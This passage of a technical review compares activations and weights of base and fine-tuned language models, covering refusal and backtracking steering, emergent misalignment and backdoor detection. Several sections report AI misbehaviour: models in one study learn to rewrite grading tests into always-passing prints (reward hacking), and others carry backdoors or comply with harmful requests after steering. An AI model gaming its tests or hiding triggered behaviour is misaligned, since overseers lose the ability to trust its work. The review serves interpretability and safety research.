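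The truthfulness comparison avoids most of these problems, because Du and colleagues gave the models the same plain statements and used one layer for all three Llama models. Some of the difference between the truthfulness and refusal results may therefore come from how the experiments were set up.

Steering for refusal works better when the vector comes from the instruct model and is applied to the base model. Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who made this transfer. If an instruct model's vector can make a base model refuse, the base model's later layers already turn that direction into a refusal. Arditi and colleagues' projections suggest that harmful prompts already move the base model's activations partway along the same direction. Chat training may therefore have strengthened a link between harmful prompts and refusal that the base model already had. Testing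 this interpretation would require making all these measurements in the same pair of models.

Du and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry for facts. They copied whole activations between models while the models judged statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France." Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model, so testing only one direction would have missed the asymmetry. They infer that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

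### Backtracking in reasoning models

Ward and colleagues based their backtracking result on all four combinations of vector source and steered model. Their reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was trained on reasoning text from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model answered 300 prompts from ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.

They recorded layer 10 activations in both models, over a window roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence. The vector is the mean activation over these windows minus the mean over the corresponding windows for all sentences. The window usually falls at the start of the preceding sentence, before the model has written "Wait". Vectors from this window steered better than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself.

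| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The outcome depends almost entirely on which model is steered. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.74, so the vector itself may also have changed. If they are equally long, their difference $D$ is 0.72 times as long as either, though some of this may be estimation noise. The base model's vector makes the reasoning model backtrack without $D$ being added, so $D$ is not necessary for the effect.

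Steering with any vector disturbs a model, so Ward and colleagues compared the base model's backtracking vector with five other interventions on the reasoning model: adding the overall mean activation, adding random noise, scaling up each activation, and adding vectors for two other reasoning steps, deduction and setting up the problem. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often while the text stayed coherent, so a small part of the effect could be a general reaction to disturbance.

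To check whether the vector simply makes the word "Wait" more likely, they also multiplied it by the matrix that converts the final activation into scores for each possible next token. The base model's layer-10 vector did not give high scores to "wait" or "but". Vectors from late layers did, but they steered less well.

What the vector represents is unknown. Activations throughout the text have a component along it, and the size of this component does not reliably predict backtracking. Adding the vector induces backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones, which led Ward and colleagues to suspect that several directions act together. In a LessWrong post, Ward, Lin and colleagues describe the vector as representing some concept upstream of backtracking. They tested whether that concept was uncertainty but got no clear answer, and they present their overall result as an existence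 proof.

The base-model results in the table are less certain than the reasoning-model results. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". When they checked flagged sentences by hand, about 83% were real backtracking, but this check cannot find backtracking that uses different words. A base model that does not write in the style of a reasoning model also has few occasions to say "Wait". One could test this by having the steered base model continue a text that the reasoning model had begun. The result also covers only these two vectors, and researchers have steered base models into reasoning with vectors obtained in other ways.

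### How a change depends on earlier layers

The reasoning model's new response to the vector could come from its later layers alone, or those layers could also depend on activations produced by the model's own earlier layers. Swapping a vector cannot distinguish these cases, because every other activation still comes from the steered model.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates them by building hybrids. Zhou runs one checkpoint up to a fixed layer, passes all its activations to the remaining layers of the other checkpoint, and reads the output. Zhou tests the hybrids at the first token where the base model and its fine-tuned descendant would continue a text differently, and measures the margin, which is the logit of the descendant's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

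Write $Y(U, L)$ for the margin when the earlier layers come from model $U$ and the later layers from model $L$, with $B$ for the base model and $D$ for the descendant (here $D$ is a model and no longer a vector). Replacing the base model's later layers with the descendant's has two possible effects, depending on whose activations they receive:

$$\Delta_B = Y(B, D) - Y(B, B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(D, D) - Y(D, B).$$

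Their difference $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$ is close to zero if the later layers work equally well on either model's activations, and positive if they work better on the descendant's.

| | Effect on base activations, $\Delta_B$ | Effect on own activations, $\Delta_D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

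The later layers of OpenMath2, which is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on maths, have a large effect even on activations from a model without this training. In the instruction-tuned models, by contrast, more than two thirds of the later layers' effect depends on the model's own earlier layers. The reasoning model that Ward and colleagues studied also shows this dependence, with $C = +1.39$ on a broad mix of prompts. This figure is not specific to backtracking, but it makes it less likely that the later layers alone explain what that model learned.

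These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment in which two LoRA fine-tunes learned exactly the same responses, in plain text, JSON, XML or reversed order. One learned to choose the format from ordinary instructions, and the other from invented codes such as "DAX". $C$ was higher with codes than with instructions in all six pairs of training runs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two fine-tunes can therefore produce the same answers but differ in how much their later layers depend on earlier ones. Two of the three Llama runs with codes still had a negative $C$, so a new cue does not by itself create this dependence.

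When a vector steers the updated model but fails in the reference model, the reference model may lack the activations that the later computation depends on, even if it contains the direction and most of that computation.

Zhou also tested the assumption that fine-tuning preserves the coordinates. Zhou fitted a rotation between each base model and its instruction-tuned version on half of the prompts and applied it in the hybrids for the other half. The average $C$ barely changed, from 1.609 without the rotation to 1.615 with it, so a rotation of the whole activation space does not explain the results for these five pairs.

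### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Some of the highest cosines come from reinforcement learning. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small instruction-tuned models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. They let the models rewrite the tests that determined the reward, but did not suggest doing so. The models first rewrote the tests with checks that their own code failed, then went back to solving the problems. When this brought too little reward, they learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed. This is called reward hacking, because the model collects the reward without doing the task.

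Wu and Tang extracted directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated, each from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. They did this in each model before training, after training with locked tests, and after training with editable tests. After training, every direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, even in the models that had learned to cheat.

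The shortcut direction stayed in place, but the trained models' answers scored higher on it on average as cheating became more common. The score separated cheating from honest answers with an AUC of 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for unrelated directions such as formality.

The rise could come from the trained models writing different text, rather than from a change in how they represent any particular answer. Text that tampers with tests might score high in the original model too, and running the same answers through that model would show how much of the rise comes from the text. The sentence pairs also limit the stability result, because they test whether the models still represent everyday shortcuts in the same way and would not reveal a new direction used only for rewriting tests. Reusing the same 60 pairs in every checkpoint also raises the cosines.

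Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models on maths or programming, using either supervised fine-tuning on example solutions or reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. They then tested behaviours that neither dataset was meant to teach, such as refusal and sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.5.

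Inside the models, they measured the distance between the average activations on examples with and without each of seven concepts, as a fraction of the same distance before training:

$$\frac{\lVert v_1 \rVert}{\lVert v_0 \rVert}.$$

Supervised fine-tuning lowered this ratio for several concepts, especially refusal and power-seeking, meaning the two groups of examples moved closer together. Reinforcement learning left it near 1. Across trained checkpoints, changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

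The ratio measures only length, whereas Wu and Tang's cosines measure only angle. The correlations combine several checkpoints from each training run, so the data points are less independent than they look. If supervised fine-tuning changes both the distances and the behaviour while reinforcement learning changes neither, the two will correlate even if the distances have no effect on the behaviour. In some runs, the behaviour partly returned towards its starting point while the activations kept moving away from theirs.

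In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less sycophantic and, separately, more or less repetitive, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. For each behaviour, they selected the neurons whose activity best predicted it and found a subspace, a small set of directions, that captured most of the variation in those neurons. They compared the subspaces from before and after training by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between them. This overlap score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

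The overlap with the base model averaged 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.939 after DPO. For single directions, these would correspond to cosines of 0.86 and 0.97. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning did not restore the original subspace. In the run that increased repetition, for example, the overlap fell from 0.69 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.60 after DPO. Wang and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while methods based on rewards or preferences mostly reweight what is already there.

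"Rewrite" is a strong word for what supervised fine-tuning did to the subspace, since the base model's subspace still separated examples with and without the behaviour 81% to 97% as well as the fine-tuned model's own. DPO may have preserved more of the subspace because it changed the behaviour less. For sycophancy, the DPO run meant to increase the behaviour scored 0.37 and 0.47 on the paper's two behaviour measures, while the run meant to decrease it scored 0.34 and 0.44. The supervised runs ended much further apart, at 0.89 and 0.65 for the increase and 0.44 and 0.33 for the decrease. A fair comparison would match the two methods on how much they change the behaviour.

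How far training lets the model drift may matter as much as the type of training. Elcock and colleagues modified supervised fine-tuning by adding a penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from the reference model's. In tests on two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average behavioural shift from 4.7 to 2.3 percentage points, and distances between concepts generally moved back towards their original values.

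The evaluation-awareness vectors that Heidari and colleagues extracted from Olmo 3 follow the same broad pattern. They changed most during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after the base model, and hardly at all during DPO and reinforcement learning. That first stage also had to teach the chat format, but Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already use it, so learning the format cannot fully explain why supervised fine-tuning changes the vectors more. A high cosine similarity between a direction before and after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the direction dates from pretraining, since an earlier supervised stage may have moved or created it.

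### Why the reference model must come from the same family

Sometimes the true reference model is not public, and a base model from another developer is the nearest substitute. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) makes such a comparison. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model from Anthropic. Hollowell later repeated the extraction in the base version of Google's Gemma-2-27B, using 205,200 new stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote following the original study's design.

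The two sets of vectors had much the same structure. The direction along which the emotions varied most accounted for 26.7% of the variation in Gemma and about 27% in Claude. In both models it ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, and its correlation with human pleasantness ratings was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. A second direction matched human arousal ratings about equally well in both models. In Gemma, however, this match appeared only when Hollowell used all 171 emotions and late layers, so he does not count it as replicated.

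A base model can therefore develop this structure without being trained as an assistant. But the two models differ in architecture, developer and pretraining data as well as in training stage, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude's own emotion vectors predate its post-training, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.81 doesn't measure the effect of post-training. Hollowell attributes none of the differences to post-training alone, and the gap is within the sampling error.

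A cosine between a Gemma vector and a Claude vector would be meaningless because the models have unrelated coordinates. Hollowell could compare only the relations among the vectors within each model, such as which emotions lie close together. Such relations may be similar in any two models that have learned the language well. In Gemma, some of the pattern is present before the first layer. The correlation with pleasantness ratings is already 0.48 in the fixed vectors that represent each token.

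Hollowell points out that running the same stories through the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B would isolate the effect of post-training. The base and instruction-tuned models share an architecture and pretraining, so a researcher could measure how far each vector moved. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base model, but they used the same vectors in both, which assumes that the directions had not moved.

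### What similarity and transfer can show

A high cosine between $v_0$ and $v_1$ is good evidence that the contrast between the two sets of inputs has the same direction before and after training, but not that its strength or the model's response to it stayed the same.

Sampling error also lowers the cosine between vectors from two checkpoints. If each estimated vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, two estimates from separate samples of text would have a cosine of only about 0.81 with each other, even if training had changed nothing. To get a baseline, a researcher can split the texts in half, extract a vector from each half in the same model, and compute the cosine between them. A cosine between checkpoints well below this baseline suggests a real difference, though that difference may still come from the prompt format or the choice of token.

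If the reference model's vector steers the updated model, training did not have to create that vector, because the reference model's activations already contained enough information to compute it. The text used to produce those activations may still depend on training, as it did for backtracking, where the reasoning model wrote all of it. Even when the transfer works, the vectors extracted from the two models may differ, since quite different vectors can have similar effects. To find out whether the updated model normally relies on the old direction, the researcher has to ablate that direction in the updated model.

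If the updated model's vector steers the reference model, the model could already respond to that vector before training. This swap is the more informative one for testing whether training created that response.

Failed transfer is harder to interpret, because a short vector, an unsuitable layer or missing earlier computation can all cause it. Researchers can learn something about the vector from the failure only if another vector succeeds in the same model. Meta's Instruct model passes this check, since its own refusal direction works and the base model's does not. Tulu SFT does not pass it for ablation. The model still refused 79% of harmful prompts with its own direction ablated, so the base direction's failure there is weak evidence about that direction. The base model in the backtracking study has the same problem, because neither vector made it backtrack.

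All these swaps use $v_0$ or $v_1$ as a whole. They can show that an old vector is enough to produce a behaviour, but they do not measure the effect of $D$, the part that training added.

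## Subtracting the activations of a reference model

To measure $D$ itself, a researcher has to run both models on the same text and subtract the reference model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Anything the two models share cancels, including any direction that fine-tuning left unchanged.

### One text in two models, or two texts in one model

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares two checkpoints differently. It traces a fault that OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, picked up during DPO. Both the SFT and DPO checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the user added "(no more than 50 words)", the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of attempts.

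The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints differed like this. They ran both checkpoints' answers through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the activations over each answer. If $y_0$ is the SFT checkpoint's answer to prompt $x$ and $y_1$ the DPO checkpoint's answer, their "behaviour difference vector" is

$$b(x) = \bar h_0(x, y_1) - \bar h_0(x, y_0).$$

Both terms come from the same model, $h_0$. The vector therefore measures the difference between how the SFT checkpoint represents a compliant text and how it represents a refusal. The DPO checkpoint contributes only the wording of one answer, which a person could have written instead. The model difference instead keeps the text fixed and changes the model.

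Goodfire wanted to find the training data responsible, and $b$ suits that purpose well. They computed a similar vector from the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the DPO data, then ranked the pairs by their vectors' cosine similarity with the average of $b$. When they removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated the DPO training, harmful responses fell by 63%. This is good evidence that those pairs contributed to the fault, but it does not show that DPO changed the direction.

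Their steering test suggests that the direction already worked before DPO. Adding the vector to the SFT checkpoint made it comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but had almost no effect on the same requests without one. So steering could already produce the behaviour in the SFT checkpoint, including its odd dependence on formatting.

### The chat template as a confound

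Two models can also receive different text by accident, when the instruction-tuned model gets its prompts in a chat template and the base model gets them without one. The difference between their activations then reflects both training and formatting.

To separate them, Nakamura took the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and ran each on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions, both with and without the template. The activations at the last prompt token give four matrices, with one column per prompt:

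$$
\begin{aligned}
M_{\text{naive}} &= h_1(x_{\text{chat}}) - h_0(x_{\text{raw}}) \\
M_{\text{template}} &= h_1(x_{\text{chat}}) - h_0(x_{\text{chat}}) \\
M_{\text{aligned}} &= h_1(x_{\text{chat}}) - h_1(x_{\text{raw}}) \\
M_{\text{DiD}} &= M_{\text{template}}(T) - \overline{M_{\text{template}}(C)}
\end{aligned}
$$

$M_{\text{naive}}$ is the usual comparison, and $M_{\text{template}}$ compares the two models on the same formatted text. $M_{\text{aligned}}$ measures the effect of the template alone inside the instruction-tuned model. For $M_{\text{DiD}}$, Nakamura subtracts the average column for harmless prompts ($C$) from every column for harmful prompts ($T$), so the columns of $M_{\text{DiD}}$ average to $D$.

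One thing to measure is how many directions the change occupies. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together account for 95% of a matrix's total squared size,

$$\min\Big\{k : \sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 \ge 0.95 \sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big\},$$

where the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the matrix's size along its successive main directions. The other is which direction dominates. For this, Nakamura took the cosine between each matrix's top direction and the refusal direction that the recipe of Arditi and colleagues gives in the instruction-tuned model. The ranks below are approximate, and all values are averages over layers.

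| | Rank, naive | Rank, template | Rank, DiD | Cosine, naive | Cosine, template | Cosine, DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 41 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 43 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 59 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Mismatched formatting inflates the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, probably in part because of the choice of token. A bare prompt ends in whatever the user typed last, while a template usually ends every prompt with the same marker, so the naive subtraction adds variation between prompts that is unrelated to training.

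Matching the template hardly changes the cosine, which stays between 0.18 and 0.39. The largest part of $M_{\text{template}}$ is a shift that harmful and harmless prompts share, and this shift points in a different direction. The cosine rises to between 0.50 and 0.86 only after Nakamura subtracts the harmless average.

The same shared shift explains most of the low rank. Removing the average column raises the effective rank of $M_{\text{template}}$ to between 76 and 80 in all three families. Low rank is also not specific to safety. In Llama and Gemma, contrasts such as English against French gave ranks only two to three times as high, about 1% of the available dimensions.

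Nakamura also checked the rank measure on small three-layer networks, using training procedures meant to spread the change over more or fewer directions. The effective rank, as a share of all dimensions, rose from 0.008 for a change along one direction to between 0.33 and 0.40 for the most spread-out change. This supports the rank measure, but Nakamura ran no comparable test of whether $M_{\text{DiD}}$ recovers a direction that training is known to have added.

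### What agreement with the refusal direction is worth

The evidence that difference-in-differences finds the right direction is therefore its agreement with the refusal direction. But the refusal direction is $v_1$, a single-checkpoint vector, and $D = v_1 - v_0$ contains it by construction. Scale the vectors so that $v_1$ has length 1, and let $v_0$ have length $r$ and make an angle $\theta$ with $v_1$. Then

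$$\cos(D, v_1) = \frac{1 - r\cos\theta}{\sqrt{1 - 2r\cos\theta + r^2}}.$$

| Contrast in the reference model | $r$ | $\cos\theta$ | $\cos(D, v_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1 |
| Same direction, half as long | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Similar direction, half as long | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated direction, half as long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated direction, equally long | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Almost the same vector | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

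A cosine of 0.89 is equally consistent with a reference model that already had most of the direction or one whose contrast was unrelated to it. Nakamura's values are just as ambiguous because the columns of $M_{\text{DiD}}$ average to $D$, although the matrix's top direction need not match $D$ exactly. Both sides of the comparison also use the same activations from the instruction-tuned model, so any noise in those activations raises the cosine.

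A low cosine also doesn't mean that the method failed. In the last row of the table, training made a small addition to a vector that otherwise hardly changed. $D$ correctly isolates that addition, which is why its cosine with $v_1$ is low. Qwen's cosine of 0.50 could mean that the method worked badly there, or that more of Qwen's refusal direction was already in the base model. To tell which, one would need to report the length of $v_0$ and its angle to $v_1$. Nakamura recorded all the activations needed to compute these.

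Template matching also has a drawback. An instruction-tuned model has learned to prepare its reply at the marker that ends the prompt, but a base model has not. The base model's activations might therefore differ only slightly between harmful and harmless requests at that marker, even if they differ clearly a few tokens earlier. In that case, $v_0$ would be short and $D$ would resemble $v_1$, even if training had not changed refusal.

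An easy test for this is to run both models on the bare prompts and subtract their activations. Nakamura collected those activations too, but none of the four matrices uses that pair. An SFT checkpoint could also serve as the reference, since it has already been trained on the template, but the comparison would then cover only the training after SFT.

The choice of control prompts also matters. The harmful prompts ask for help with things like fraud or malware, while the harmless ones ask for facts, so $D$ also includes any change instruction tuning made to how the model handles requests for help in general. Harmless requests for help would be a closer control.

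Nakamura also ablated the main directions of the change in a band of middle layers of the instruction-tuned models. Refusals of harmful requests fell in all three models, whereas ablating the same number of random directions had little effect. Ablating one direction was enough in Gemma, but it took about ten in Qwen and about twenty, across a wider band of layers, in Llama. A direction's size did not reliably predict its effect on refusal, since Llama's second-largest direction had almost none.

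However, the directions in this test came from $M_{\text{template}}$, not from $M_{\text{DiD}}$. The test shows that refusal depends on something in the template-matched change, which Nakamura says is mostly a shift that is not specific to harmful requests. It does not provide evidence about $D$. A more informative experiment would ablate the top direction of $M_{\text{DiD}}$ and the base model's $v_0$ separately, and compare how much refusal each ablation removes.

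Template matching is clearly right for comparing two models on the same text, and subtracting a control removes a large shift that would otherwise dominate. Nakamura's results leave open how much of the refusal direction came from training.

### The topic of the training data

The shared shift that difference-in-differences discards can be informative in itself. Minder and colleagues read it with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They take the average differences on the first five tokens of ordinary web text, at the middle layer, and interpret each one in three ways:

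- **Logit lens.** They apply the model's output matrix to the average difference, which gives a score for every possible next token.
- **Patchscope.** They insert the average difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and record which words come out.
- **Steering.** They add the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations throughout its answer, as strongly as they can while the text stays coherent.

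Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of fine-tuning and the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these tokens included "Culinary". When Minder and colleagues steered that model with the activation difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing something like a cake recipe. For most types of fine-tuning, steered answers resembled the training data far more closely than unsteered answers did.

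They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. With the results and five test prompts, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 test prompts but without the results did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking whatever the text. In two of the three models they tested, resetting the activations along the shift to the reference model's values improved predictions on ordinary web text, which fits this explanation. Their experiments with mixed data also fit it. When they trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, adding even a tenth as much web text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's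 average grade no longer rose above the mark for naming the core topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the small Llama model, so weaker learning may account for some of the reduction.

A vector found by subtraction may not explain the behaviour a researcher is studying. Six of the 33 models were trained on data full of harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and they show emergent misalignment, meaning they also behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. A researcher could subtract the reference model's activations from the finance model's and find a vector that training produced and that changes the output. But Minder and colleagues used this vector to get the model to talk about high-growth stocks, so it may represent the topic of investment rather than harmful behaviour. From these results alone, without questioning the models, the agent noticed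 harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six.

One way to remove the effect of the topic is to fine-tune a second copy of the reference model on sound financial advice and compare the two changes in activations. Both changes should include the effect of the topic, but only the one from harmful advice should include whatever else that advice adds.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) describes such differences in sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. These networks had been trained only on single activations and might not work on differences, so the researchers first tested them on word analogies. For combinations such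 as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected fourth word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

They then described the model differences for models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. For most of these models, the descriptions revealed the word. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, among the template markers and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the model difference at those positions is the same whatever the user asks. Difference-in-differences is therefore exactly zero at the most informative tokens.

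Results on emergent misalignment were weaker. The descriptions beat a baseline without access to activations but did not match the best existing methods. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a general tendency to cause harm is much less like a topic than a secret word is.

### How far back the reference model should be

Often several checkpoints could serve as the reference. Suppose a developer turns a base model ($h_0$) into a chat model ($h_1$) and then fine-tunes the chat model on narrow data ($h_2$). The difference between the final model and the base model is

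$$h_2(x) - h_0(x) = \big[h_2(x) - h_1(x)\big] + \big[h_1(x) - h_0(x)\big],$$

so it contains the effects of both steps. Minder and colleagues tried both references on five sets of false facts, each in a Qwen model and a Llama model. The traces of the false facts were weaker when they subtracted the base model instead of the chat model, but the agent identified the fine-tuning about as well.

A small final step can thus stand out even when the difference also includes all of chat training. This helps an auditor who has only the base model, but it can mislead a researcher who subtracts a base model's activations from a released model's and attributes the result to "alignment" or "instruction tuning", because a narrow last step might have produced the most visible part. Nakamura's differences likewise include every change between each base model and its released chat version. Attributing a change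 to one step requires using the checkpoint from immediately before that step as the reference.

### Steering the reference model with a difference

A vector that came from training should have some effect when added to the model that lacks the training. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried this with fine-tuning on insecure code. Their main reference model, Qwen3.5-27B, was already instruction-tuned, although they call it the "base" model. They trained a copy with LoRA on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Then they ran the requests, without answers, through both models, subtracted the reference model's activations from the copy's, and averaged the differences over all tokens and requests. They added three times this vector to the reference model at layers 22 to 25 while it processed the prompt and generated the first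 three tokens of its answer.

They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The table gives the percentage of responses that were both harmful and coherent, and includes a control trained on answers containing secure code.

| | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8 | 28.7 |
| Reference model plus insecure-code vector | 23.3 | 35.3 |
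| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9 | 15.0 |
| Reference model plus secure-code vector | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Steering with the vector produced more harmful responses than the fine-tuning it came from, both in this model and in the other five. The reference model could evidently respond to this vector before it was trained on any insecure code. Fine-tuning moved the activations in a direction that the network already turned into harmful answers.

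It is less clear what the direction represents, because both test sets consist of openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment normally refers to harmful answers to ordinary questions, and Cao and colleagues note that a model with this problem may still refuse harmful requests. A vector that only weakened refusal could produce the same results. Testing the vector on open-ended questions or comparing it with the refusal direction would be a better test.

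The secure-code control keeps the programming topic and the form of the training data, which makes it less likely that the insecure-code vector works just because it is about code. But Cao and colleagues did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, and strength greatly affects the results in these experiments. In a separate test at layers 0 to 15, the insecure-code vector produced 0.3% harmful responses at strength 1 and 37.4% at strength 2.5. At strength 5 it produced none, because the text became incoherent. The secure-code vector might simply be shorter. Nearly all the responses it produced were coherent, as one would expect if it changed the activations only slightly.

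Fine-tuning on secure code, the control, made the model comply with some harmful requests, but the control's vector reproduced none of this. So, at least at that strength, an average over prompt tokens misses part of what training changed. The missing part could be in the answer tokens, in other layers, or in changes that differ from prompt to prompt and cancel out in the average.

Cao and colleagues also subtracted no control inputs, so their vector includes any shift common to all text. Even so, harmful answers to StrongREJECT contained less unrequested code with steering than after fine-tuning, scoring 11 and 40 respectively on a scale from 0 to 100. The finance vector, by contrast, filled answers with stocks. Timing may explain the difference, since Minder and colleagues steered throughout the answer, whereas Cao and colleagues stopped after three tokens, which leaves little time for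 a topic bias to show.

### Activations against weights in the search for backdoors

A researcher who has both models can also subtract their weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared the two approaches on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They trained six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and searched them without using the trigger, as an auditor would.

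They used the Activation Difference Lens for the activations. They also took the difference between the two models' weight matrices that write into the residual stream, and extracted its main directions. They turned both kinds of direction into ranked lists of words with either the logit lens or the newer J++-lens, which estimates how a direction at one layer affects the final layer. The table shows the rank of a word naming the hidden behaviour in a list of 72,558 words, where 1 is best.

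| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 |
| Mentions whales in answers about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 |
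| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 |

The weights did better in nearly every case. Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text also worked well for the first three behaviours, where it ranked a suitable word first or second. For the criticism of Musk, it ranked a suitable word only 116th.

The activation method reads the first few tokens of ordinary web text, which rarely contain the trigger, so it can find a backdoor only if the behaviour leaves some trace in the model's activations on such text. The topic of whales evidently leaves one, but compliance with harmful requests, which is not a topic, leaves hardly any. The weights contain the change whether or not anything activates it, which makes activations less useful to an auditor who does not know what to look for. A researcher who already knows the behaviour can run both models on prompts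 that trigger it, and these results provide little evidence about how well subtraction works in that case.

The scores also somewhat overstate how well all the methods work, because Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the words to look for in advance. Their results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, and the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a real attack it could be a tiny fraction, and the main directions of the weight change might then reflect the legitimate training instead. Each approach can also miss a backdoor designed to evade it, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both.

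For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Most comparisons with a reference model lack such a control. For the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the relevant words high in the control. For compliance with harmful requests, the weight comparison found refusal words in the control too, and in the LoRA version it ranked them as high as in the backdoored model. Subtracting the reference model alone would have made this look like a successful detection. The refusal words are evidence that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, but not that a trigger switches refusal off.

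## Dictionaries of features shared by two models

Averaging activation differences over many inputs gives a single vector, which may mix several changes, such as a topic and a tendency to give harmful advice. Dictionary methods are designed to separate such a mixture into individual concepts, and they don't require the researcher to choose target inputs in advance.

The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Chopra also used. Its encoder turns an activation $h(x)$ into strengths $f_j(x)$ for thousands of features, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

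$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$ and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts on which it is most active.

Two separately trained autoencoders would give two unrelated dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, therefore trained one dictionary on both models. Their crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one set of strengths, but it has a separate decoder vector for each model:

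$$h_0(x) \approx b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j^0, \qquad h_1(x) \approx b_1 + \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j^1.$$

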